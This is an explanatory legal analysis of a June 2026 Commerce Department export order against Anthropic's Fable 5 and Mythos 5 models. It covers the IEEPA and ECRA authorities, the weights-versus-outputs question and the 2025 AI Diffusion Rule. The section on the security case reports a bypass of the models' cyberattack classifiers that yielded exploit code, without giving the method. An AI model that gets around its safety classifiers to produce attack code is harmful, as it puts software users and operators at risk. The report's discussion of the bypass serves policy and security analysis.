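# US export orders on AI models: whether they cover outputs as well as weights, and whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes them

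## Weights, outputs and the two statutes

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or sharing them with foreigners at home. The US Commerce Department runs the controls on civilian products that also have military uses. In June 2026 it used them to order the developer Anthropic to obtain a license before providing either of two AI models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

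The order raised two legal questions. One is whether a control on a model also covers the outputs it sends to users who never receive a copy of the model. The other is whether the president could base such an order on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which grants emergency powers over foreign economic dealings. Both answers depend on what a user of a model receives and what each statute requires.

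### Weights and outputs

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection between two nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the model works through examples during training, and how an algorithm adjusts the weights when it makes a mistake, to improve its performance. Large models have many weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

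The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, defined weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the model's output in response to an input. One model can have several sets of weights: those at the end of initial training, those at checkpoints along the way, and those of versions the developer has tuned further.

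Running a model takes its weights, its architecture (the plan of how the nodes connect) and enough computing power, but not its training data. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and architecture together as the entire functioning model. Anyone who has both can run the model where the developer can't see it, retrain it on new material, remove its safeguards or pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back.

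An output is what the model produces in reply to one prompt, whether text, code or an image. To write text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change while this happens, and the same weights can produce a limerick for one customer and a working program for the next.

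A model's output can itself be a set of weights. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers had two commercial language models write the weights of a neural network that then steered a real tractor. These weights belonged to the tractor's controller, not to the language models, so a rule about weights has to specify which model's weights it covers.

### What passes between user and provider

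Remote access means using a model that runs on the provider's computers, without receiving its weights. The tractor experiment is a useful example because the researchers saved every request and response. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 through the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to the provider's. They sent message text and got back text, capped at 100,000 tokens a turn for OpenAI's model and at most 128,000 for Anthropic's. The researchers' software resent the whole conversation to Claude at each turn, while OpenAI's server kept track of the conversation itself.

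Everything else happens on the provider's machines. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls this black-box access, in which the user chooses the input and sees the output but not the computation in between. Some providers return a little more, such as the probability the model assigned to its own answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model that returned its internal states. It also found none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both several years old, that gave probabilities for tokens the user chose.

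Remote access takes several forms, of which the chat app is the most familiar. An API lets customers build the model into their own products. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API, training a version of the model on examples the customer supplies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts all of these as closed, since nobody outside the provider can download the weights. Unlike the other forms, fine-tuning creates new weights for the customer, who still never receives them.

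### Three transactions

Three simple cases separate the things that an export rule might be about:

- (a) The Toronto server: a US lab copies a model's weights to a server in Toronto.
- (b) The Toronto prompt: a developer in Toronto sends a prompt to a model running in the United States and receives an answer.
- (c) The San Francisco engineer: a French engineer at the lab in San Francisco opens the weights.

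The Toronto server holds a full copy of the weights, even if everyone with a password to it is American. With the Toronto prompt, the weights stay where they are, and text crosses the border once in each direction. When the engineer opens the weights, nothing crosses a border, and the case concerns export law only because of her nationality. This assumes that she is in San Francisco on a work visa and has neither permanent residence nor asylum.

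### IEEPA: powers that need an emergency

The emergency statute is the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA. Congress passed it after committees found in the 1970s that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. It was meant to limit the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which amendments in the 1930s had turned into a source of sweeping peacetime power over transactions at home and abroad. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study, covers this history.

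Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the president may use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must declare a national emergency with respect to it. The president may then use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. An IEEPA order about an AI model would therefore have to rest either on an existing emergency that fairly covers the danger or on a newly declared one.

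The main grant of power, § 1702(a)(1)(B), lets the president investigate, block while an investigation is pending, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain activities. These include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting, along with "dealing in" and "transactions involving". The activities must involve "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and either the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction.

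An order freezing a bank account can have all five parts. The Treasury blocks (verb) the withdrawal (activity) of a deposit (property) that belongs to a foreign official (foreign interest) at a bank in New York (US jurisdiction). If any of these is missing, § 1702(a)(1)(B) does not authorize the order.

The list includes exporting, but the text ties it to foreign-held property, like everything else on the list. For the Toronto prompt, a lawyer defending an IEEPA order would have to name some property and explain what interest the Canadian developer has in it. The statute does not define "property" or "interest", but § 1704 lets the president issue regulations that do. In practice, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most IEEPA sanctions, writes the definitions. Two other powers in § 1702 matter less here. One covers foreign exchange, certain bank transfers,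 and imports and exports of currency or securities, and the other lets the president confiscate enemy property during armed hostilities or after an attack.

Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, humanitarian donations (with some exceptions), information and informational materials, and transactions that are ordinarily part of travel.

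Oversight under IEEPA consists mostly of consultation and reporting. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report immediately on why the circumstances amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, and report again at least every six months. The companion National Emergencies Act of 1976 also requires the president to decide each year whether to renew the emergency, which some experts regard as a formality. Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies invoking IEEPA up to January 15, 2024, of which 39 were still running. The first, declared in 1979 over the hostages Iran took at the US embassy, was among them. Congress had never tried to end one until 2023. The need to declare an emergency has therefore not been much of an obstacle for presidents, and the limits in § 1702 are likely to constrain them more.

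### ECRA and the export regulations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) can be used without a national emergency. It is in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021) and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

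ECRA applies to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", in tangible or intangible form. The president must control the export of items subject to US jurisdiction, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer to a new user or use within the same foreign country. Section 4812 of the U.S. Code applies these controls whatever the business arrangement, so a gift or a joint venture is treated the same as a sale. The section also covers some activities of US persons directly, but only those relating to a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

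The statute defines "export" to include two acts. The first is sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". The second, which lawyers call a deemed export, is releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second is narrower because it leaves out commodities and any software that is not source code. A foreign person is, roughly, any organization not set up under US law, or any individual who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

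If weights are an item, the Toronto server falls under the first half of the definition of "export". The San Francisco engineer falls under the second half if weights are technology or source code and opening them is a "release", which the EAR define separately. The regulations would then treat the release as an export to France, because they assign a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The engineer is also a "United States person" under ECRA, which defines the term to include anyone physically in the country. The Toronto prompt is harder to classify because the answer leaves the United States but the weights do not, and Congress's 2018 definitions do not mention AI models or remote access.

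Whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a second list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. The Secretary can attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it. BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by "specific notice", in what practitioners call an is-informed letter. A separate section, § 4817, sets up an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Commerce can then impose controls on those technologies, including interim controls by notice to a single company. At a minimum, it must normally require a license to export them to any country under a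 US embargo, including an arms embargo.

Congress exempted most of Commerce's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that requires agencies to take public comment on their rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. A company that objects to a license requirement therefore lacks the usual way to challenge it in court. But Commerce can impose a civil penalty only after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing on the record.

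### One order, one source of power

The export law before ECRA dated from 1979, and when it lapsed, presidents kept its regulations in force under IEEPA. For long stretches before August 2018, an order under the EAR was thus an exercise of emergency power. ECRA ended that by giving the regulations their own statute, while § 4826 of the U.S. Code preserved existing rules and licenses. Older court rulings about the EAR can therefore be rulings about IEEPA, depending on their date.

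Today the powers are separate. ECRA leaves other export-control laws unchanged and only requires the president to coordinate with the sanctions agencies. A Commerce letter under ECRA does not declare an emergency or identify foreign-held property, and an OFAC sanction does not add anything to Commerce's list of controlled items. The government could invoke both statutes in one document, but it would have to meet the conditions of each. The penalties are nearly the same. Willful violations of either law carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater ($250,000 in IEEPA's text, $300,000 in ECRA's). A company convicted under IEEPA can also lose its export privileges under ECRA for up to ten years.

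The two statutes overlap most in their exceptions. Under § 4813(b) of the U.S. Code, Commerce may not use ECRA to control the export of any item that IEEPA's exceptions bar the president from controlling, apart from certain humanitarian donations, and § 4817 repeats the bar for emerging technologies. A company that could show that its model, or the model's answers, fell within one of those exceptions could therefore raise it against an order under either statute. ECRA's text points against the Harvard Law Review essay's description of the protection for informational materials as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack.

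## The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. When Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, it warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026).

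At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could have either model. Within hours, the company turned both off for every customer, American or foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown and said the company's other models would stay available. Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost every day.

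Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 on June 26 but left Fable 5 under the full order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the second letter, he dropped the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

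A third letter withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and access began to return on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Reuters reporters also saw this letter. In it, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Commerce thus still claimed the authority to impose the controls. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that AI companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

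### The wording of the letter

Bloomberg News obtained the June 12 letter and published it on June 16. Its story, which News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's main sentence in full. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants on a particular application, before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models. The requirement also covered any "deemed export or deemed re-export". A deemed re-export is a release in one foreign country to a citizen of another, as when someone in Canada shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague.

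The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The reference to destinations covers an American in Toronto, and the reference to foreign persons covers a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which is a little narrower than Lutnick's wording.

In every passage quoted by the press and legal commentators, the letter controls the model. The Harvard Law Review essay, which is based on the published letter, reports that Lutnick named both models as the items that needed a license. It also quotes the two restricted acts, "sending or taking" the model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary by Cyber Security News that Heal Security reposted,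 also describes the controls as applying to the model throughout. Neither account quotes any reference in the letter to weights, and the essay notes that the letter did not refer to individual outputs. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

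But "model" can mean either the weights and architecture or the product that customers log in to and pay for.

### Three readings

Before the letter was public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the order was ambiguous and might control the weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

If the order controlled only the weights, Anthropic would have needed a license to put a copy of them on a server abroad, such as one in Toronto, and another for each foreign employee who could open them, even one working in San Francisco. Customers, including those in Toronto, could have kept using both models, since the weights never reach them. Rozenshtein thinks this reading fits export law best, but he notes that it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever was worrying the government.

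A control on dangerous outputs would have required Anthropic to keep certain answers, such as working attack code, from foreign persons. The argument for it rests on the EAR's definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Some cyberattack tools are controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build one might itself be technology. Anthropic could have complied by blocking such answers for everyone, without checking nationality, and both models could have stayed online if the blocking worked well enough. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been mainly concerned with offensive outputs. But the letter does not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use, and an order restricting certain answers would normally describe those answers.

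If the order controlled any use, the Toronto prompt would need a license as well, even if the developer only wanted help with a cover letter. Anthropic would have had to know where each person was before answering and, for people in the United States, their citizenship or immigration status. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) read the order as aimed at the "mere usage" of the models. Another law firm's client note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

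Anthropic acted on the widest reading of the order. The order took effect at once, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Boston has an American one. Lutnick had also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters story that the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's wide reading lost it some weeks of revenue but spared it the risk of prosecution for reading the order too narrowly.

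The second letter suggests that Anthropic correctly guessed what Commerce meant. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as writing on June 26 that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". Nothing in the reports suggests that these partners would receive the weights. Their foreign employees would be sending prompts, and would not have needed an exemption if the original order had covered only weights.

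The same letter lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff but left Fable 5 restricted. If the two products share one underlying model, that makes little sense as a rule about weights, because an engineer could open the same weights under one name but not the other. It would make more sense if Anthropic had tuned the two versions separately, which its public account doesn't rule out. The distinction is easier to understand as one between two services with different customers. This doesn't settle whether remote use is legally an export, which depends on older rules about cloud software.

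### The is-informed power

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS created these controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, to keep American products and know-how away from the intelligence arms of certain foreign militaries.

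The section's general rule requires a license to export any item subject to the EAR only if the exporter knows that the item is meant for a military-intelligence end use or end user in a listed country. Those countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with others under tighter embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea.

Paragraph (b) covers exporters who do not know that their item will reach such a use or user. BIS may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will do so. The item need not be on the control list, as long as it is subject to the EAR. That made the power useful here, because no entry on the list covered Anthropic's models. The notice takes effect without public comment.

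The definition of a military-intelligence end use is quite narrow. It covers developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing certain military items, or building something into them, in support of a military-intelligence end user. Such an end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services, such as Russia's GRU. Finding bugs in a bank's software does not obviously meet this definition. The government has a better argument under the end-user half of the rule, which applies when an item is for one of these organizations, wherever the organization is located. If the GRU could use Fable 5, its purpose in doing so would matter less.

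According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS had earlier sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licenses for sales to particular customers in China that might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. But the June 12 letter did not single out any customer or country. Mayer Brown finds some public evidence for the risk, given what the models can reportedly do, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

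A defender of the order could answer that "diversion" makes a short list of countries useless. An intelligence officer in Moscow can open an account that appears to belong to someone in Toronto, and a seller of remote access has no shipping address to check. This is a fair argument for controlling more than the listed countries, but it does not explain why the order had to cover a French engineer on Anthropic's staff, whom the company could identify. The regulation allows BIS to control "specific exports" because of a risk, and the word "specific" means very little if an order can cover every export to everyone.

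The licensing procedure also fits poorly. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence end use or end user. For most of Anthropic's foreign customers, there would have been no such information to include. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so applying for a license for each user was not a realistic way to comply.

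### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other authority Lutnick cited is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The provision has no list of hostile countries, so it looks like a better basis for a worldwide order, but it has its own condition.

The U.S. Code sets out two steps. The first, in subsection (a), is the interagency process for identifying essential technologies, which includes a period for public comment. The president leads the process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. It excludes technologies that certain other control regimes already cover. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would slow its spread.

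Commerce acts only at the second step. Subsection (b)(1) requires the Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and permits interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Commerce can therefore impose an interim control without writing a regulation, but on the plain text the technology must still have been identified under subsection (a).

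On June 18, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public process before it identified the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass that process. (The letter cites § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the process, which is in subsection (a)(2).) They also asked for the facts and technical evaluations behind the finding about military intelligence, and whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same standard.

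Kessler testified at the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as license applications. That answer is reasonable under § 744.22(b), which gives the power to BIS without mentioning other agencies, but weak under § 4817, which covers a technology only after an interagency process has identified it. Commerce could still point to an earlier identification that covered these models, but none of the published accounts of the letter mentions one.

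The level of control is another difficulty. When setting it, the Secretary must consider under § 4817 which countries already face export restrictions, and the likely end uses and end users. The strictest level, a license requirement for everyone everywhere, would need some explanation on both counts. The Secretary also need not require a license when a US company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers, so a control on a commercial AI product is optional under this provision.

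Commerce can use the first power quickly and on almost any item, but only for particular exports that might reach particular militaries. It can use the second worldwide, but only for a technology that the government has already identified. Citing both in one letter does not let Commerce combine the speed of the first with the breadth of the second. At least one of them must justify a worldwide order on its own, and the public record does not show that either did. In a lawsuit filed on June 23, a customer argued, among other things, that the order exceeded Commerce's authority.

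No published account reports that the letter relied on IEEPA. Mayer Brown lists ECRA and the EAR as the letter's two substantive grounds, Bloomberg and Reuters describe it as an export-control order, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA as a law the administration might have used instead. The quoted wording also fits the export regulations, which use the terms "deemed export", "transfer (in-country)" and "foreign person". The quotations mention neither a declared emergency nor property in which a foreigner has an interest. The House members asked Lutnick to identify every other authority he relied on, and the ones they suggested were all in ECRA.

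### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government's case began with the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, only the safeguards kept a very large public from using those abilities, so a way around them was serious.

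Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, reported finding such a way shortly after the release. Rozenshtein recounts the administration's version of what followed, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In that version, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and Commerce acted as a last resort. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in the Fox Business story *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). According to Reuters, Lutnick described the risk in his letter as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was "based on our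 evaluation of the risks".

Anthropic replied that there had been very little to fix. It said that when it shut the models down, it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said that before the launch, government testers in the United States and Britain, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal bypass. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

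In a more detailed account on June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But it said that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office inside the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

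The company ran these tests on its own product, and they address only part of the government's concern. They show that this bypass unlocked nothing special, but they don't rule out that a later one could. They still matter for the legal standard, because § 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military's intelligence service. Kimi comes from a Chinese company. If it could already do everything the Amazon report described, withholding Fable 5 from China's military would not have denied the military those abilities, and Commerce would have had to base its finding on something outside the report.

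## The January 2025 rule that put model weights on the control list

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the export regulations already had an entry for AI model weights, but the government was not enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created the entry in the last week of the Biden administration, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it is also the only US rule written for weights, and it shows how BIS distinguished having a model from using one.

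BIS issued the rule under ECRA, citing its general powers in §§ 4812 and 4813 of the U.S. Code, and did not need a declared national emergency. The amended parts of the EAR also list IEEPA among their legal authorities, but those lists cover every provision in each part, including much older ones.

### What category 4E091 covers

Model weights are entry 4E091 on Commerce's control list, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry covers the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defines parameters as any values the model learned in training. Because BIS classed weights as technology, both halves of ECRA's definition of "export" apply to them.

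An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The count includes initial training and any later fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. BIS gave the example of a single network layer with N weights. For each piece of training data, computing the output takes 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model that uses all of its one trillion weights for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

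BIS called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. It chose not to set a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little.

Published weights are exempt. So are the weights of models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever is higher. The entry also exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal weights weaker than those they could download for free. The effective threshold can therefore rise as open models improve.

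Weights trained abroad are also subject to the EAR if they meet the description in 4E091 and come from a data center whose advanced chips or servers are subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers used such chips. A French company that trained a large closed model on them in Paris would have to check American rules before giving the weights to a Brazilian customer, and could not avoid this by finishing the training on other chips.

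### Who may receive the weights

An exporter needs a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, but companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, including Canada, France, Japan and Taiwan, are exempt under certain conditions. They may keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the building meets strict security standards. For example, the server area cannot have windows, and the weights must be stored on devices that no other organization uses.

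For companies headquartered anywhere else, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, is inconsistent about the listed countries. One passage describes a presumption of denial for every application, while another describes a presumption of approval for those countries. The binding text sets a presumption only for companies from outside the list. BIS justified the presumption of denial by warning that a terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model.

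Suppose the US lab's model is closed and over the threshold. Copying its weights to the Toronto server is an export, but the lab can use the exception if the building qualifies. If the lab instead gave the weights to the Toronto branch of an Indian company, it would need a license and would probably not get one.

When the French engineer opens the weights in San Francisco, the lab makes a deemed export to France. But the rule waives the license requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed countries, which include the United States. The waiver depends on the employer and the type of job, not nationality, so a Chinese colleague with the same kind of job would qualify, while a visiting French academic would not. The June 2026 order, by contrast, initially required a license for Anthropic's foreign staff as well.

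### Remote use and outputs

The Toronto prompt needs no license under the rule. In the preamble, BIS wrote that people around the world would still be able to use the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". BIS intended strict control of the weights to limit the danger while remote access spread the benefits. The binding conditions for approved data centers likewise let operators offer API access to models and rent out computers for inference (running a trained model), unless the government puts equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

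This leaves open whether remote use is an export. A rule that adds no new restrictions leaves any older ones in place, and BIS could permit something it believed it had the power to control. The preamble also refers exporters to the EAR's separate end-use controls, which include the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick later used. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the June order did not contradict the rule. The order was still a sharp change of policy, since BIS had treated remote access as the safer alternative to exporting weights seventeen months earlier.

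The rule does limit one remote service, renting out computers to train models over the threshold. If a US cloud company provides this service to a customer whose parent company is outside the listed countries, BIS expects the cloud company to ask whether the customer plans to export the trained model. Unlike inference customers, training customers receive the model's weights.

The rule does not require a license for outputs, and it does not address whether an answer can itself be controlled technology. An essay in Just Security argues that existing law already allows some answers to be controlled, but notes that neither BIS nor the State Department, which controls arms exports, has issued authoritative guidance.

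Outputs do matter when someone uses them to train another model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by one other model, the operations spent generating that data count toward the new model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train that model count too. Suppose the developer in Toronto spends 10^24 operations training a small model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's weights would then count as over the threshold. If the training used chips subject to the EAR, the developer would need a license to export those weights, even though they could receive the answers without one.

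The security standards also cover the interfaces through which people use a controlled model. Operators must limit how much information can come out through these interfaces, and must take extra precautions if someone could extract the weights within six months. BIS was concerned here that a user might reconstruct the weights, regardless of what the answers contained.

### Published weights and secret ones

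The exemption for published weights comes from a general exclusion in § 734.7 of the EAR. Software or technology is "published", and therefore not subject to the regulations, once it is available to the public, for example on a public website, without restrictions on passing it on.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exclusion, which covers widely disseminated software, gave Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the June order. If Fable 5 counted as published, the military-intelligence provision could not apply to it, since that provision covers only items subject to the EAR. The regulation's examples give this argument some support, because they include subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public.

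But journal subscribers receive the articles themselves, whereas Fable 5 subscribers received only answers and could not pass on the weights. BIS read § 734.7 the same way in the Diffusion Rule. It applied the test to the weights and called a model closed if they were unpublished, even if the public could use the model through a chatbot. If wide use counted as publication, 4E091 would have exempted many of the commercial models it was written to cover.

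The exclusion could still protect an answer that a user posts on a public website. It might also have helped Anthropic if the letter controlled the public product rather than the weights. But then Commerce would first have to explain how a product that runs on the provider's computers is exported at all.

### A rule announced as rescinded

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the agency told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, and promised a replacement.

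To repeal a regulation that has already taken effect, BIS has to publish an amendment; an announcement is not enough. The Harvard essay describes the rule as rescinded but cites only the announcement. In June 2026, Mayer Brown called the government's position a "non-enforcement policy", and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes 4E091 as "currently not enforced". The rule therefore appears to remain part of the EAR, with BIS choosing not to apply it.

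This left Commerce without a working entry for weights in June 2026. Commerce could have resumed enforcing 4E091, but that would have been awkward for an administration that had condemned the rule, and it would not have had the same effect as the order. The entry would have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if their training had reached 10^26 operations. Even then, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers and employing its permanent foreign staff.

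The rule might have helped Commerce meet the requirement in § 4817 to identify an emerging technology before controlling it. BIS had studied advanced models with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and Commerce could argue that this study counted as identification. But BIS based the rule on other sections of ECRA and did not take public comment before the rule took effect. The rule also controlled weights, so it is weak support for an order about remote use.

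Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish a future control with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

### Open weights in 2026

Published weights are outside the EAR wherever they come from. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exemption makes 4E091 largely symbolic, because every open-weight model qualifies automatically. That claim is slightly overstated, since some open-weight licenses put conditions on redistribution, but BIS did treat open-weight models as published.

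BIS justified the exemption partly by the state of open models in January 2025. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it believed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued the use of open models by small companies and independent safety researchers. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", which suggests that it thought it could require a license for publication if the balance changed. Weights remain subject to the EAR until their developer publishes them, so BIS could try to stop the release. That would raise the free-speech questions that courts first considered for encryption code in the 1990s.

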